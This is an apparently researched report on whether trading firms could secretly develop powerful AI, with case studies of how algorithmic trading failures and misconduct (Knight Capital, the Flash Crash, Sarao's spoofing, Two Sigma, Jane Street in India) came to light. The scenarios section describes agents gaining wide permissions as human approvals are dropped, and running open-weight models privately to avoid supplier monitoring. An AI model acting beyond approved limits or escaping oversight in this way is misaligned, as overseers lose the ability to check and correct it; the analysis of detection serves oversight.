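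DeepSeek's prices offer some support for his view. The company charges $0.60 per million output tokens for its V4.1-Flash model and much less for input, with double rates at busy times, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. If it had charged the highest rate, $1.20 per million, for all 100 trillion tokens its most popular model processed on OpenRouter in that November week, it would have earned $120 million. The true figure is probably a small fraction of this, because agents mostly reread old input, which costs very little. Jane Street averaged about $760 million a week in trading revenue in 2025.

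The comparison is rough because DeepSeek also sells through other channels, American laboratories charge more, and Jane Street's revenue depends on thousands of staff and a lot of capital. A laboratory could also trade with its model while selling access to it. Selling access would reduce the trading profits only if customers used the model to find the same trades.

A limit on Mollick's argument comes from the size of the market. Large purchases push up the price. Return to the $50 share, on which the firm expected to make two cents after costs, and suppose that every 10,000 shares it buys add half a cent to the average price it pays. If it buys Q blocks of 10,000 shares, its expected profit is

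profit = 10,000 × Q × (2 − 0.5Q) cents.

Buying one block earns $150, two earns $200, and four earns nothing. Buying more blocks can't raise the profit above $200, but a better forecast can. If a new model found trades worth four cents instead of two, the maximum would rise to $800. A superhuman forecaster would still face a limit, but a much higher one than today's firms do.

Competition lowers profits further. Chinese quantitative funds more than doubled their assets in less than a year, to over 2.6 trillion yuan, according to CFi.CN's *AI量化基金吸金狂潮 规模一年翻逾倍* (2026). In the first four months of 2026, funds that use models to beat a share index outperformed it by only about 4% on average, less than half the previous year's margin. The fall is smaller than it looks if the earlier margin covers a full year. The fall also reflects many funds making similar trades, so it is poor evidence of what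 one far better system could earn.

A firm that kept its best work secret would also find it harder to attract investors and recruit AI researchers. DeepSeek's published models helped it attract investors, and trading firms have become more open to recruit researchers.

### DeepMind's trading project

An AI laboratory has tried trading for itself at least once. Dastin (2025) first reported this in *Google's top AI executive seeks the profound over profits and the "prosaic"*, a Reuters investigation based on interviews with dozens of people. Around the end of 2015, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, began talks with the asset manager BlackRock about "DeepTick", a project to apply AI to trading. DeepMind later decided to work alone, with a team of more than 20 researchers and engineers.

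One of Dastin's sources said the AI sometimes outperformed the market in simulations. That is much easier than making money in a real market, where trades move prices and rivals respond. Former employees also said that markets were complex enough to challenge even AI. Three people said that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, was focused on other things, and one said that the project "fizzled out".

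In *DeepMind Secretly Assembled ~20-Person Team to Train AI for High-Frequency Trading*, another AI-generated article, Smith later described a covert attempt to compete with Renaissance Technologies that ended when Google's leaders ordered it closed. Dastin reported neither the rivalry nor the order. Smith's article relies on an unnamed report, so Dastin's version deserves much more trust.

The project counts somewhat against Mollick's prediction. DeepMind had excellent researchers and a rich parent company, but it gave up a potentially profitable trading system while Hassabis concentrated on other work. However, its models were far weaker than today's, and it had no superhuman AI to hide. A laboratory that had one would be much more tempted to keep it secret and trade with it.

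### Renting or adapting a model

A trading firm can use a general AI system without training one. The agents that these firms already use often run on models rented from AI laboratories. According to Blockworks, the rented models are not good enough at predicting prices, so the firms build price models themselves. They therefore have little reason to train a general model, which would cost billions of dollars and probably be worse than what they can rent. Even Feng's company, Cosmic Dawn, which exists to pursue AGI, chose to build on existing models.

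Renting also limits secrecy, since the supplier processes every request and may monitor for misuse. A firm that wants privacy can download an open-weight model and run it on its own chips. One such model, V4.1-Flash, has 552 billion parameters and a licence that allows commercial use. Nobody outside the firm would see how it changed the model or what it asked the model to do.

Adapting a model can cost far less than training one. DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours, of which DeepSeek used only 5,000, about 0.2%, for the final stage, teaching the trained model to follow instructions and reason better. At the assumed rent of $2 per GPU hour, that stage would cost $10,000. Teaching a model to work on long tasks as an agent would take more GPU hours, but a firm with thousands of GPUs could make many attempts.

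Running agents is cheap too. Suppose a firm keeps 1,000 agents working around the clock, each producing 50 tokens a second. Together they would produce about 4.3 billion tokens a day, which would cost about $2,600 at DeepSeek's off-peak price, plus the cost of input. A large trading firm could run a hundred times as many agents.

Researchers are already building agents for the work these firms do. *R&D-Agent-Quant* (Li, Yang et al., 2025) presents a group of agents that develop both trading signals and the models that use them. *AutoScientist-Quant* (2026) extends the idea to coding agents that improve themselves as they conduct investment research. The Chinese fund manager Lingjun says AI now helps it find signals, form hypotheses and test them on past data (资文, *头部量化灵均资本最新发声*). Lingjun also says data, computing power and talent can all be bought, and that good investment ideas are what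 distinguish a firm. If agents begin to supply those ideas as well, people will direct less of the process.

### Would the staff keep quiet?

People who build a secret system can leave and talk about it. Jane Street's secret options strategy became public about a year after the firm began using it, once two traders had left for a rival. AI researchers also move between laboratories and trading firms, so any remarkable result would interest many people in both industries.

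DeepMind's project shows how long a secret can last. More than 20 people worked on it, yet Dastin's report appeared almost ten years after the first talks with BlackRock. Former employees eventually talked, but long after anyone could have acted on the information. The project had also produced little. A major success would have given the people involved a stronger reason to talk, but also more money to lose by talking.

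A firm could also keep a general AI system secret without hiding the whole project. Jane Street advertises its GPUs and openly recruits AI researchers. It could keep doing both without disclosing what its best system can do, and perhaps only a small team would know. Most of the staff might believe that the chips were for price prediction.

### Three scenarios

A trading firm would most plausibly produce a narrow system that predicts prices better than its rivals' systems but cannot do much else. Jane Street, XTX and HRT are openly trying to build one, and such systems may already exist. Firms would keep them secret by default, since they never publish their price models. Such a system could disrupt a market or learn to manipulate it, but it could not write software or deceive a colleague in an email.

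A rented or adapted general agent with wide permissions is also plausible, and it matters more for AI safety. The firms already have agents that read internal messages and write code, but we lack evidence that any firm lets an agent spend money, change live trading systems or pursue a goal for weeks without approval. Audited programs still check what the models propose at HRT, and people do so at Man Group. A firm could remove these checks. Under pressure from faster rivals, it might drop one approval after another, and no single change would look like a decision to build a powerful autonomous system. If it judged the agent mainly by profit, it might never test what else the agent could do.

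An independently trained frontier system is the least plausible of the three for now. A few trading firms have enough computing power to pass the 10^26 mark, but there is no public evidence that any has tried to train a general model on that scale. They would start behind the laboratories, and they can rent better models from them immediately. Training their own would become more plausible if the laboratories kept their best systems to themselves, since a trading firm could then get such a system only by building it.

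An owner might also want to build AGI for its own sake. Liang turned High-Flyer towards AGI when it could have kept using its chips to trade, and he had near-total voting control, so nobody inside the firm could outvote him. He chose to publish the results, but another owner with the same control might keep them secret.

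## How did sudden trading-algorithm failures come to light?

Some trading software failures move prices so far from normal that they can't be hidden. Automated trades did this in August 2007, May 2010, August 2012 and May 2022, and other people noticed within minutes, or within days in the 2007 case. Finding out why took from about six weeks to two years. The four cases show how much outsiders can learn about a trading firm's software when it fails in a public market.

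### August 2007

During the week of 6 August 2007, many quantitative hedge funds that traded shares suffered unprecedented losses at the same time. These funds bought shares their models predicted would do well and sold short a similar value of shares predicted to do badly. Selling short means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back at a lower price. If the whole market falls, the gains on one side roughly cancel the losses on the other. The remaining profit is usually small, so the funds borrow heavily to increase it.

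Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?*, proposed that someone had quickly closed one or more large portfolios of this kind. The speed suggested a forced sale by a multi-strategy fund or a proprietary trading desk, possibly because a lender had demanded more collateral.

An example with invented numbers shows how one fund's sales can hurt another. A fund with $100 million of capital has bought $400 million of shares and sold short another $400 million. A second fund with similar holdings has to close its positions, so it sells the shares the first fund owns and buys back those the first fund has sold short. The shares the first fund owns fall by 2%, and those it has sold short rise by 2%. It loses $8 million on each side, or 16% of its capital, although nothing has changed at any of the companies. Its positions still total $800 million, but its capital is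 down to $84 million, so they are now 9.5 times its capital instead of 8 times. To get back to 8 times, it must close $128 million of positions. That pushes the same prices further in the same directions and hurts a third fund with similar holdings.

The funds disclosed little about their holdings or trades, so Khandani and Lo had to reconstruct the week from outside. They used a database of hedge-fund returns and simulated a simple strategy on real share prices. Each day, the strategy gives share i the weight

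w_i = −(r_i − r_m) / N,

where r_i is the share's return on the previous day, r_m is the average return of all the shares and N is the number of shares. The strategy therefore buys the previous day's losers and sells short its winners. It stands in for the funds' real strategies, which were more complicated. The simulated portfolio lost almost 7% in three days and won back most of that on the fourth, 10 August. At the invented fund's level of borrowing, the three-day loss would have been more than a quarter of its capital. A fund that closed its positions on the third day to survive would have missed the recovery.

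In a later paper with the same title, Khandani and Lo (2011) used transaction records to estimate when the selling took place. Their simulations pointed to a short wave on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the market's opening until 1 p.m. The selling began with shares in financial companies. Khandani and Lo also simulated a fast market-making strategy, which lost heavily that week but made money before and after it. They inferred that market makers had temporarily withdrawn money from the market from 8 August, leaving fewer firms to absorb further sales. They also found signs that the trouble had begun in July and lasted until the end of the year.

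The funds could see their losses in their own accounts. Someone watching a share index would have seen much less, because heavy selling of some shares and heavy buying of others largely cancel out. Khandani and Lo finished their first draft only 45 days after 6 August, but they called their later findings "conjectures" and did not identify the fund that had started the selling.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

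On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour. The staffs of the CFTC and the SEC investigated together. Their report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, begins its account with the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Futures are contracts to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date.

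At 2:32 p.m., an asset manager began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. Daly, in *The Telltale Trade*, names the firm as Waddell & Reed. Its algorithm aimed to sell a fixed share of recent trading volume, whatever the price:

sales in this minute = 0.09 × contracts traded in the previous minute.

If 20,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the algorithm would try to sell 1,800 in the next. If 100,000 changed hands, it would try to sell 9,000. The rule works well when heavy trading means there are many willing buyers.

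Much of the trading that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They bought some of the contracts and soon began selling them, often to one another, which the joint report calls "hot-potato" trading. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Every trade counted towards the volume, so the algorithm sold faster even though few buyers wanted to keep the contracts. It completed the sale in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size by the same firm had taken more than five hours.

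At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. New buy orders arrived during the pause, and the price steadied and then rose. Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms had set their systems to stop trading after a sudden price change so that staff could check for errors. Without those firms buying, some shares sold for a cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices that differed from earlier ones by at least 60%.

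Anyone watching prices could see the crash of 6 May 2010, but the official explanation came in stages. Twelve days later, the CFTC and SEC staffs published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), warning that further data might change the findings. The final report followed on 30 September, almost five months after the crash, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. No single figure captures the loss, because the money lost by traders who sold too cheaply went to those who bought from them.

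People still disagree about the cause. The joint report describes a chain of events that starts with the large sale. CME Group, which owns the futures exchange, had testified in May that its markets worked properly. No participant had reported a trade made in error, and the exchange had not cancelled or repriced any trades. CME Group had an obvious interest in defending its exchange, but the report's own figures also suggest that the large sale was only part of the cause. The algorithm had sold about 35,000 contracts by the time of the pause, and it sold the rest while prices were recovering.

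In a 2017 study, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined the exchange's record of individual E-mini transactions on the day of the 2010 Flash Crash and the three days before it. They found that the most active high-frequency traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell, which counts against the idea that these firms caused the crash by suddenly behaving differently. Critics of high-frequency trading reply that the firms' usual behaviour was the problem, because once they had bought as much as they were willing to hold, they sold into a falling market and drove the price down further. Both views can be true, since a firm that quickly sells whatever it buys does little harm when there are plenty of other buyers but can do a lot when there are few.

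The CFTC later attributed the crash to manipulation by a lone trader, Navinder Sarao, according to The DESK's *CFTC & SEC*. Everyone had seen the crash, but the joint report did not mention him, even though its investigators had spent almost five months on the case.

None of these accounts depends on a broken program. The selling algorithm followed its rule and the high-frequency traders' systems behaved as usual, but together they produced a crash. Testing any one program alone would probably have missed the danger.

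### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, an American broker and market maker, accounted for about a tenth of trading in American listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its systems flooded the market with unintended orders for about 45 minutes. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how a mistake made seven years earlier caused the failure.

The system, SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. One of its old functions, Power Peg, counted the shares it had traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and did not test Power Peg again. If anything restarted Power Peg after that, it would send orders indefinitely.

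In July 2012, Knight updated SMARS to handle the New York Stock Exchange's new programme for small investors' orders. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure that required a second person to check, and nobody did. On the eighth server, the flag for the new programme would still start Power Peg.

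Knight had a chance to discover the fault before the market opened. From 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When trading began at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly. The eighth received 212 customer orders and kept sending smaller orders for each, even after it had been filled. Another part of Knight's software recorded that the orders were complete but did not pass this on to SMARS.

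SMARS made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 19,000 for each customer order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, about 7% of their combined value.

Senior staff at Knight quickly saw a large position building up in an account that held, among other things, trades the firm could not match to an order. The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could stop new orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account collected trades from several sources, nobody could quickly tell where the growing position had come from.

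Knight also had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Its technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and the next orders started Power Peg on those servers too.

In 75 of the shares, Knight accounted for more than a fifth of all trading and contributed to price changes of over 5%. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other traders bought or sold at much worse prices than they otherwise would have, while others got better ones.

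The SEC published its order on 16 October 2013, more than 14 months after the failure. It was the SEC's first enforcement action under its market access rule, and Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings (SEC, 2013). Outsiders could have seen from price data that someone was trading erratically in these shares, but the SEC needed Knight's internal records to explain the missed server and the unread emails.

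The investigation also found that Knight had an earlier warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem but did not consider whether its other systems could also send bad orders. Five months later, its chief executive signed the annual certificate that the market access rule required. The certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied, because of a drafting error he did not notice.

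### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

A typing mistake started the Citigroup failure. On a British bank holiday, a trader at the bank's London securities business wanted to sell $58 million of European shares to offset part of a client's trade. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the events almost minute by minute.

The trader meant to sell $58 million of a share index but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the value in dollars. One unit was worth more than $7,600, so the order came to $444 billion. The trader checked a figure that normally showed the order's value, but the software could not get the index price from an outside data feed and used −1 instead. It multiplied 58 million by −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right for a sale of $58 million. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader did not check them.

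At 8:56 a.m., a box appeared with 711 warnings, only the first 18 of which were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that the system allowed traders to override. One warning should have shown the order's total value but could not without price data. That warning was also at the bottom of the list, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024). A final box did show a total of about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

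Citigroup's controls stopped most of the order at different points, as the FCA's figures show:

| What happened | Orders for individual shares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Limits that traders cannot override blocked part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system rejected more because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Automatic checks suspended more after trading had begun | 242 | $163 billion |
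| The rest remained free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The algorithm was also designed to spread its sales over the whole day. By the time the trader cancelled the order at 9:10, Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, which was 0.3% of the mistaken order but 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. A broad European share index fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales. The FCA writes that the fall "coincided" with the sales but does not say that Citigroup caused all of it. The bank lost $48 million.

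The staff responsible for catching such errors missed this one. The desk that normally monitored the bank's own automated orders was on leave, and the desk covering for it received 284 alerts about unusually large orders but did not pass them on. As prices fell, the covering staff called other trading desks and checked newswires to find out why, not realising that their own firm was selling.

A second monitoring team used software that had filtered out most of the alerts. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the order, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied. The trader had found the mistake alone, after looking at a risk report at 9:07 that showed a large and rapidly growing short position.

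A fixed limit on the total value of an order would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used such a limit since May 2013, but the London desk had none. The bank also had a control that stopped trading in a share after a large price change. In March 2020, it raised the threshold from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and it did not review the change until after the incident.

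The PRA had criticised Citigroup's weak controls in 2019, 2020 and 2021, and there had been several smaller incidents. In May 2021, for example, a software bug sent about 600 orders a second for a single share. The exchange discovered the problem, but Citigroup's system generated more than a million orders before staff stopped it. The same bug had disabled the control that should have alerted the bank's own monitors.

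Citigroup kept the PRA informed and fixed most of the problems its internal reviews found. In November 2021, the PRA told the bank to commission an outside review of the technology behind its high-frequency trading. But the bank did not put the missing limit in place before May 2022. Supervisors can know that a firm's controls are poor without knowing which gap will cause the next failure.

In July 2022, the PRA ordered an outside expert to review the incident and the bank's controls. Citigroup added the missing limit within two weeks of the failure, but the public waited about two years for a full official account. The FCA and PRA announced their fines on 22 May 2024. The fines totalled £61.6 million, according to Foot Anstey's *Citigroup issued with £61M fine for human error*.

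### Public prices and private records

In all four cases, the harm passed through a public market. An unintended order does damage when someone trades with it, and the trade leaves a record of the price. In the three later cases, prices showed within minutes that something was wrong. In 2007, outsiders could see the pattern only if they knew how quantitative funds chose their shares.

Prices rarely show who caused a failure and almost never show why it happened, so investigators needed private records. The SEC, FCA and PRA could demand them from Knight and Citigroup, and their reports are detailed enough to identify a single server or a single field on a screen. Kirilenko and colleagues had the futures exchange's transaction records and could study different kinds of trader separately. Khandani and Lo had no comparable records from the funds, so their explanation of August 2007 is still a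 hypothesis. Outsiders could notice a violent failure at a secretive trading firm, but they might not be able to understand it unless someone had the legal power to demand the firm's records.

These cases are evidence only about failures that move prices sharply. Knight's broken code sat on its servers from 2005 to 2012, and Citigroup's London desk went without the crucial limit for nine years after New York had adopted it. Neither fault moved prices in that time, so prices gave outsiders no reason to ask about it. The four cases also don't show how many other faults firms have quietly corrected or never found. Sharp price moves would not expose an AI system that did harm without placing unusual orders.

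## How were hidden faults and misconduct found?

Many problems inside a trading firm never move prices enough for an outsider to notice. Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, placed deceptive orders for nearly six years before American authorities charged him. An employee of the hedge fund manager Two Sigma allegedly tampered with its models for 21 months. India's securities regulator began examining Jane Street's options trading only after the firm sued two former traders over it. The public learned of Jane Street's worst monthly loss because the firm was borrowing money.

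### Navinder Sarao

Sarao traded E-mini futures from his parents' house and used spoofing, which means placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead others about supply or demand. LaBerta (2015), an FBI agent, described how it worked in *United States of America v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. Just after 11 a.m. Chicago time on 4 May 2010, the lowest price any seller was asking was $1,172.50. Sarao placed four orders to sell 600 contracts each, at prices from $1,173.25 to $1,174.00. The average order in the market was for seven contracts. Other traders could see the ten best prices on each side, so it looked as if someone wanted to sell 2,400 contracts. Whenever the price moved, Sarao's software moved his orders to keep them about three price steps away from the best offer, where they were unlikely to be filled. It changed the orders 608 times in 12 minutes, then cancelled them all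 without selling a contract.

A large supply of sell orders tends to make other traders lower their prices. The investigators' analysts studied a sample of days in April and May 2010. Buy and sell orders differed by about 500 contracts on average when Sarao was not using this technique, but sell orders exceeded buy orders by about 3,000 when he was. Meanwhile, he sold real contracts and bought them back at slightly lower prices.

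Sarao's distortions were too small for anyone to find by watching prices alone. On 27 April 2010, he bought and sold 95,229 E-mini contracts, each worth about $60,000, and made $821,389 after fees, or $8.63 a contract. That is less than the smallest price step, a quarter of an index point, which is worth $12.50 at $50 a point.

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) first contacted Sarao in March 2009 about orders he was entering and cancelling before the market opened. A year later, it told his broker that he had caused 1,613 rejection messages in five minutes. LaBerta believed that other traders received these messages when they tried to trade with orders Sarao had already cancelled. A compliance officer at the broker saw that Sarao was using an automated program and deleting "a huge amount of orders a second". Sarao apologised and said he had been showing a friend what high-frequency traders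 did all day. When the German exchange Eurex questioned him in July 2010, he said he entered and deleted every order by hand.

The CME's written reminder that orders must be genuine is dated 6 May 2010, the day of the Flash Crash. That day, Sarao kept his false orders in the market from 12:17 to 2:40 p.m. New York time. They made up 20% to 29% of all E-mini sell orders on the exchange. Over the whole day, he changed orders for more than 20 million contracts, more than the rest of the market combined.

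A whistleblower led the authorities to him. This anonymous client of the law firm Hagens Berman spent hundreds of hours analysing data and took the results to the CFTC, which the firm says prompted the investigation. The firm has an interest in praising its client, but Bloomberg's *Flash Crash Trader’s 10-Year Spoofing Saga Gets Hollywood Ending* also credits a whistleblower. A getAbstract summary of a book by the journalist Liam Vaughan describes a Chicago trader, probably the same person, who was testing a new system on data from the day of the crash. He noticed large sell orders that moved with the price but never traded. Regulators could have found the same pattern, but the trader had a commercial reason to study the data closely.

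The whistleblower could also receive a reward, since the CFTC pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects in a case, according to City AM's *Why the “flash crash” whistleblower is in line for millions*. A court ordered Sarao to pay about $38.6 million, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). If the agency had collected it all, the award would have been $3.9 million to $11.6 million. But Sarao had lost about $70 million to dishonest investment promoters, so the CFTC may have collected much less.

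The CFTC filed its case in April 2015, less than three weeks before its deadline for bringing charges, the fifth anniversary of the Flash Crash. It accused Sarao of using his layering program on more than 400 trading days and of making over $40 million from E-mini trading (CFTC, 2015). Fortune (2015) reported that this was the first time American regulators had alleged that manipulation played a part in the crash.

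How much Sarao contributed to the crash is still disputed. The CFTC alleged only that his orders helped create the conditions for it. Fortune (2016) reported on a study by former SEC commissioner Joseph Grundfest and two professors that examined trading by the millisecond and found it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders caused the crash. His layered orders were gone before the steepest fall, although he kept placing other large orders until 2:45. In 2016 he admitted contributing to the extreme imbalance of orders that day, which is compatible with the study's conclusion.

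Sarao pleaded guilty and was sentenced in 2020 to one year of home confinement. By then he had spent many hours teaching investigators to recognise spoofing. The government used what he told them to reprogram its detection software, and prosecutors have since charged more than a dozen other people, according to Bloomberg. The authorities already had records of the orders, but they needed an outsider to find Sarao, and then needed his help to find other offenders.

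### Two Sigma

Two Sigma, a New York hedge fund manager with nearly $60 billion of assets, uses many models to forecast the prices of securities. According to an SEC order issued in January 2025, staff knew by March 2019 that employees could change the settings of live models without authorisation, but the firm did not deal with the problem until August 2023. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties without admitting or denying the findings.

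The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) alleges that Jian Wu, a model designer at Two Sigma, exploited the weakness by secretly altering at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. He allegedly told the firm that these models were producing unique forecasts, when his changes had made them largely copy the forecasts of models it already had.

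A simplified example shows how copies can distort trading. Suppose a firm averages three forecasts whose errors are independent, each with a variance (a measure of spread) of σ². The average has a variance of σ²/3. If the third forecast secretly copies the first, the firm is really giving the first a weight of two thirds and the second a weight of one third. The variance becomes

(2/3)²σ² + (1/3)²σ² = 5σ²/9,

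and the typical error rises by about 29%. The firm also bets twice as much on the first forecast as it intended. The SEC says that Wu's changes led Two Sigma to trade in amounts and concentrations that differed from its intended strategies.

Wu altered models at Two Sigma after the firm had approved them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*. Prosecutors also allege that he tested models on data that gave a false picture of how they would perform. Two Sigma paid him about $23 million for one year. When the firm discovered the changes, he allegedly made more to hide what he had done. Two Sigma fired him in 2024. Prosecutors announced charges of wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering in September 2025, when Wu was a fugitive. No court has tested the allegations.

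The public learned of the tampering in October 2023, when reporters obtained a letter that Two Sigma had sent to its investors. In it, the firm said that a researcher had "engaged in intentional misconduct" that helped some clients and hurt others, Hedgeweek reported. Later that month, the Wall Street Journal reported the size of the gains and losses, according to Hedgeweek's *Two Sigma values rogue researcher gains and losses at $620m*. Funds in which employees invest alongside outsiders had gained $450 million, while other portfolios, mostly clients', had lost $170 million. The changes had added about $280 million across the whole firm, so anyone who checked only total profits would have seen no reason to worry.

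Two Sigma repaid the clients who had lost money. Its duty to those clients also helps explain why it disclosed the problem to people outside the firm. Jane Street and other proprietary trading firms have no fund investors to notify, so if an employee secretly changed one of their models, the firm could correct the damage, bear the loss and tell nobody.

The SEC's January 2025 order also found that Two Sigma had broken a rule protecting whistleblowers. The firm's separation agreements required departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. Anyone who had complained confidentially would have had to lie, reveal the complaint or refuse to sign. The order does not show that anyone kept quiet about Wu's models for this reason. But some staff who knew of the weakness could have left during those four years, and a former employee is one of the few people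 who can tell a regulator about a fault that has not yet affected prices.

### Jane Street in India

Jane Street sued Millennium to protect its Indian options strategy, but a hearing in April 2024 accidentally revealed the strategy. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) later wrote that press coverage of the lawsuit had led it to begin examining the firm's trades. On 3 July 2025, SEBI accused Jane Street of manipulating share indices, barred it from the Indian market and ordered it to hand over 48.4 billion rupees (about $567 million) of alleged unlawful gains.

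An option gives its owner the right to buy or sell something at a set price. A put option, which gives the right to sell, becomes more valuable when the price falls. India has an enormous market in options on the Bank Nifty, an index of bank shares. SEBI alleged that on some days when these options expired, Jane Street bought the banks' shares and futures in the morning to push the index up, while using options to bet on a fall. According to SEBI, it then sold the shares and futures later in the day, and the index went down.

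This example uses invented numbers to show how the alleged scheme works. The firm buys $500 million of bank shares, which lifts the index by 1%, from 50,000 to 50,500. Other traders now price options as if the higher level were correct. The firm builds an options position that will gain about $35 million if the index falls by 1%, then sells its shares, and the index drops back to 50,000. The firm loses perhaps $3 million on the shares because its own trades moved prices against it, but it makes $35 million on the options. Its net profit of about $32 million comes mostly from the people who traded options while the index was artificially high.

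In its main example, SEBI calculated that Jane Street bought about 43.7 billion rupees of shares and futures on the morning of 17 January 2024 while building an options position equivalent to a bet of about 321 billion rupees on a fall. The firm then lost about 0.6 billion rupees on the shares and futures and made about 7.3 billion on the options.

Jane Street denied manipulation and told its staff the trades were "basic index arbitrage trading". Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive. Suppose options prices imply an index level of 50,250 while the shares imply 50,000. A firm can buy the shares and use options to sell the index at the higher level. It collects the 250-point difference whether the index rises or falls, and its trades bring the two prices closer together. This is a normal and useful part of a market maker's work.

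The case depends largely on the relative sizes of Jane Street's two positions, one in options and the other in shares and futures. In a pure arbitrage they are roughly equal, so a gain on one offsets a loss on the other. By SEBI's figures, the options position was more than seven times as large, which left Jane Street with a big bet on a fall in the index. But size alone does not prove manipulation, because a trader may honestly expect the index to fall, or may build up a large options position by selling to many eager buyers. SEBI has to show that Jane Street bought the shares to move the index. A trader's messages or the instructions given to an algorithm might settle that, but a list of trades is consistent with both manipulation and legitimate trading.

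In February 2025, before the order, India's National Stock Exchange had also sent Jane Street a letter of caution at SEBI's request. SEBI alleged that the firm traded in a similar way again in May. Jane Street deposited the money later in July 2025, and SEBI allowed it to resume trading. In September, Jane Street appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal and complained that SEBI had withheld documents the firm needed for its defence. SEBI's order was interim, so its findings were provisional.

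The exchange where Sarao traded and India's securities regulator, SEBI, both had access to trading records long before anyone brought a case. In India, the missing information was that one foreign firm, Jane Street, was earning extraordinary sums from a particular kind of option. Its competitors might have guessed this, but Jane Street itself revealed it in court by suing traders who had left. A rival that chose not to sue could have kept the same fact secret for longer.

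### Jane Street's $15 billion loss

Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026, its first losing month in about a decade, according to *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month* (Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez, 2026). The loss came from investments, a large part of it from a stake in the hedge fund Situational Awareness. Nobody has reported a fault in Jane Street's trading algorithms.

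Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started Situational Awareness in 2024 to bet on companies that would benefit from AI. The fund lost 67% of its value in July 2026 as AI shares fell, and it sold most of its share portfolio to Citadel, Sen and Saini (2026) reported for Reuters. It had borrowed enough to build holdings worth roughly four times its own capital, according to PPC Land (2026). At that ratio, a 17% fall in the portfolio's value would erase about two thirds of that capital. On 30 and 31 July, the fund's banks demanded more cash or collateral (margin calls), which forced the sale.

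Jane Street had invested $2.5 billion in the fund, and its stake had grown to about $10 billion. It lost up to $7 billion of this in July, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in eFinancialCareers' *Morning Coffee*. The other $8 billion or so of the loss came from reducing its other AI-related holdings. Bloomberg's reporters also mention bad bets on Asian shares. Even after the loss, Jane Street had made more than $40 billion in net trading revenue in 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. A partner, Turner Batty, told staff that the firm's short-term trading "seems more profitable than ever".

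Jane Street's July loss, which would have bankrupted many companies, became public only because the firm was refinancing its debt. It wanted to replace about $11 billion of publicly traded debt and borrow some more, so it had to tell prospective lenders about the loss. The Financial Times reported the figure on 14 August. Bloomberg puts the new bonds at $14.6 billion, with the asset managers Pimco, Capital Group and Fidelity among the buyers. eFinancialCareers gives $16.4 billion, possibly because two digits were swapped.

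The same deal will make the next such loss harder to see. The new debt is private, so fewer people will receive regular reports on the firm's finances, according to PPC Land. eFinancialCareers writes that Jane Street will no longer have to publicly disclose its profits and losses. It also reports that the deal cost $200 million to arrange and will cost $200 million a year more than the old debt. The firm also used the deal to exchange floating interest rates for fixed ones and to raise money for technology and new trading strategies, so not all of that cost was for privacy.

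Some information will still come out. Jane Street regularly files a list of certain investments with the SEC. The list published in August 2026 included options covering $576 billion of shares that gain value if share prices fall, and options covering $473 billion that gain value if prices rise. Outsiders cannot work out the firm's profits from such a list. Jane Street's lenders will presumably receive accounts, and journalists may again obtain them.

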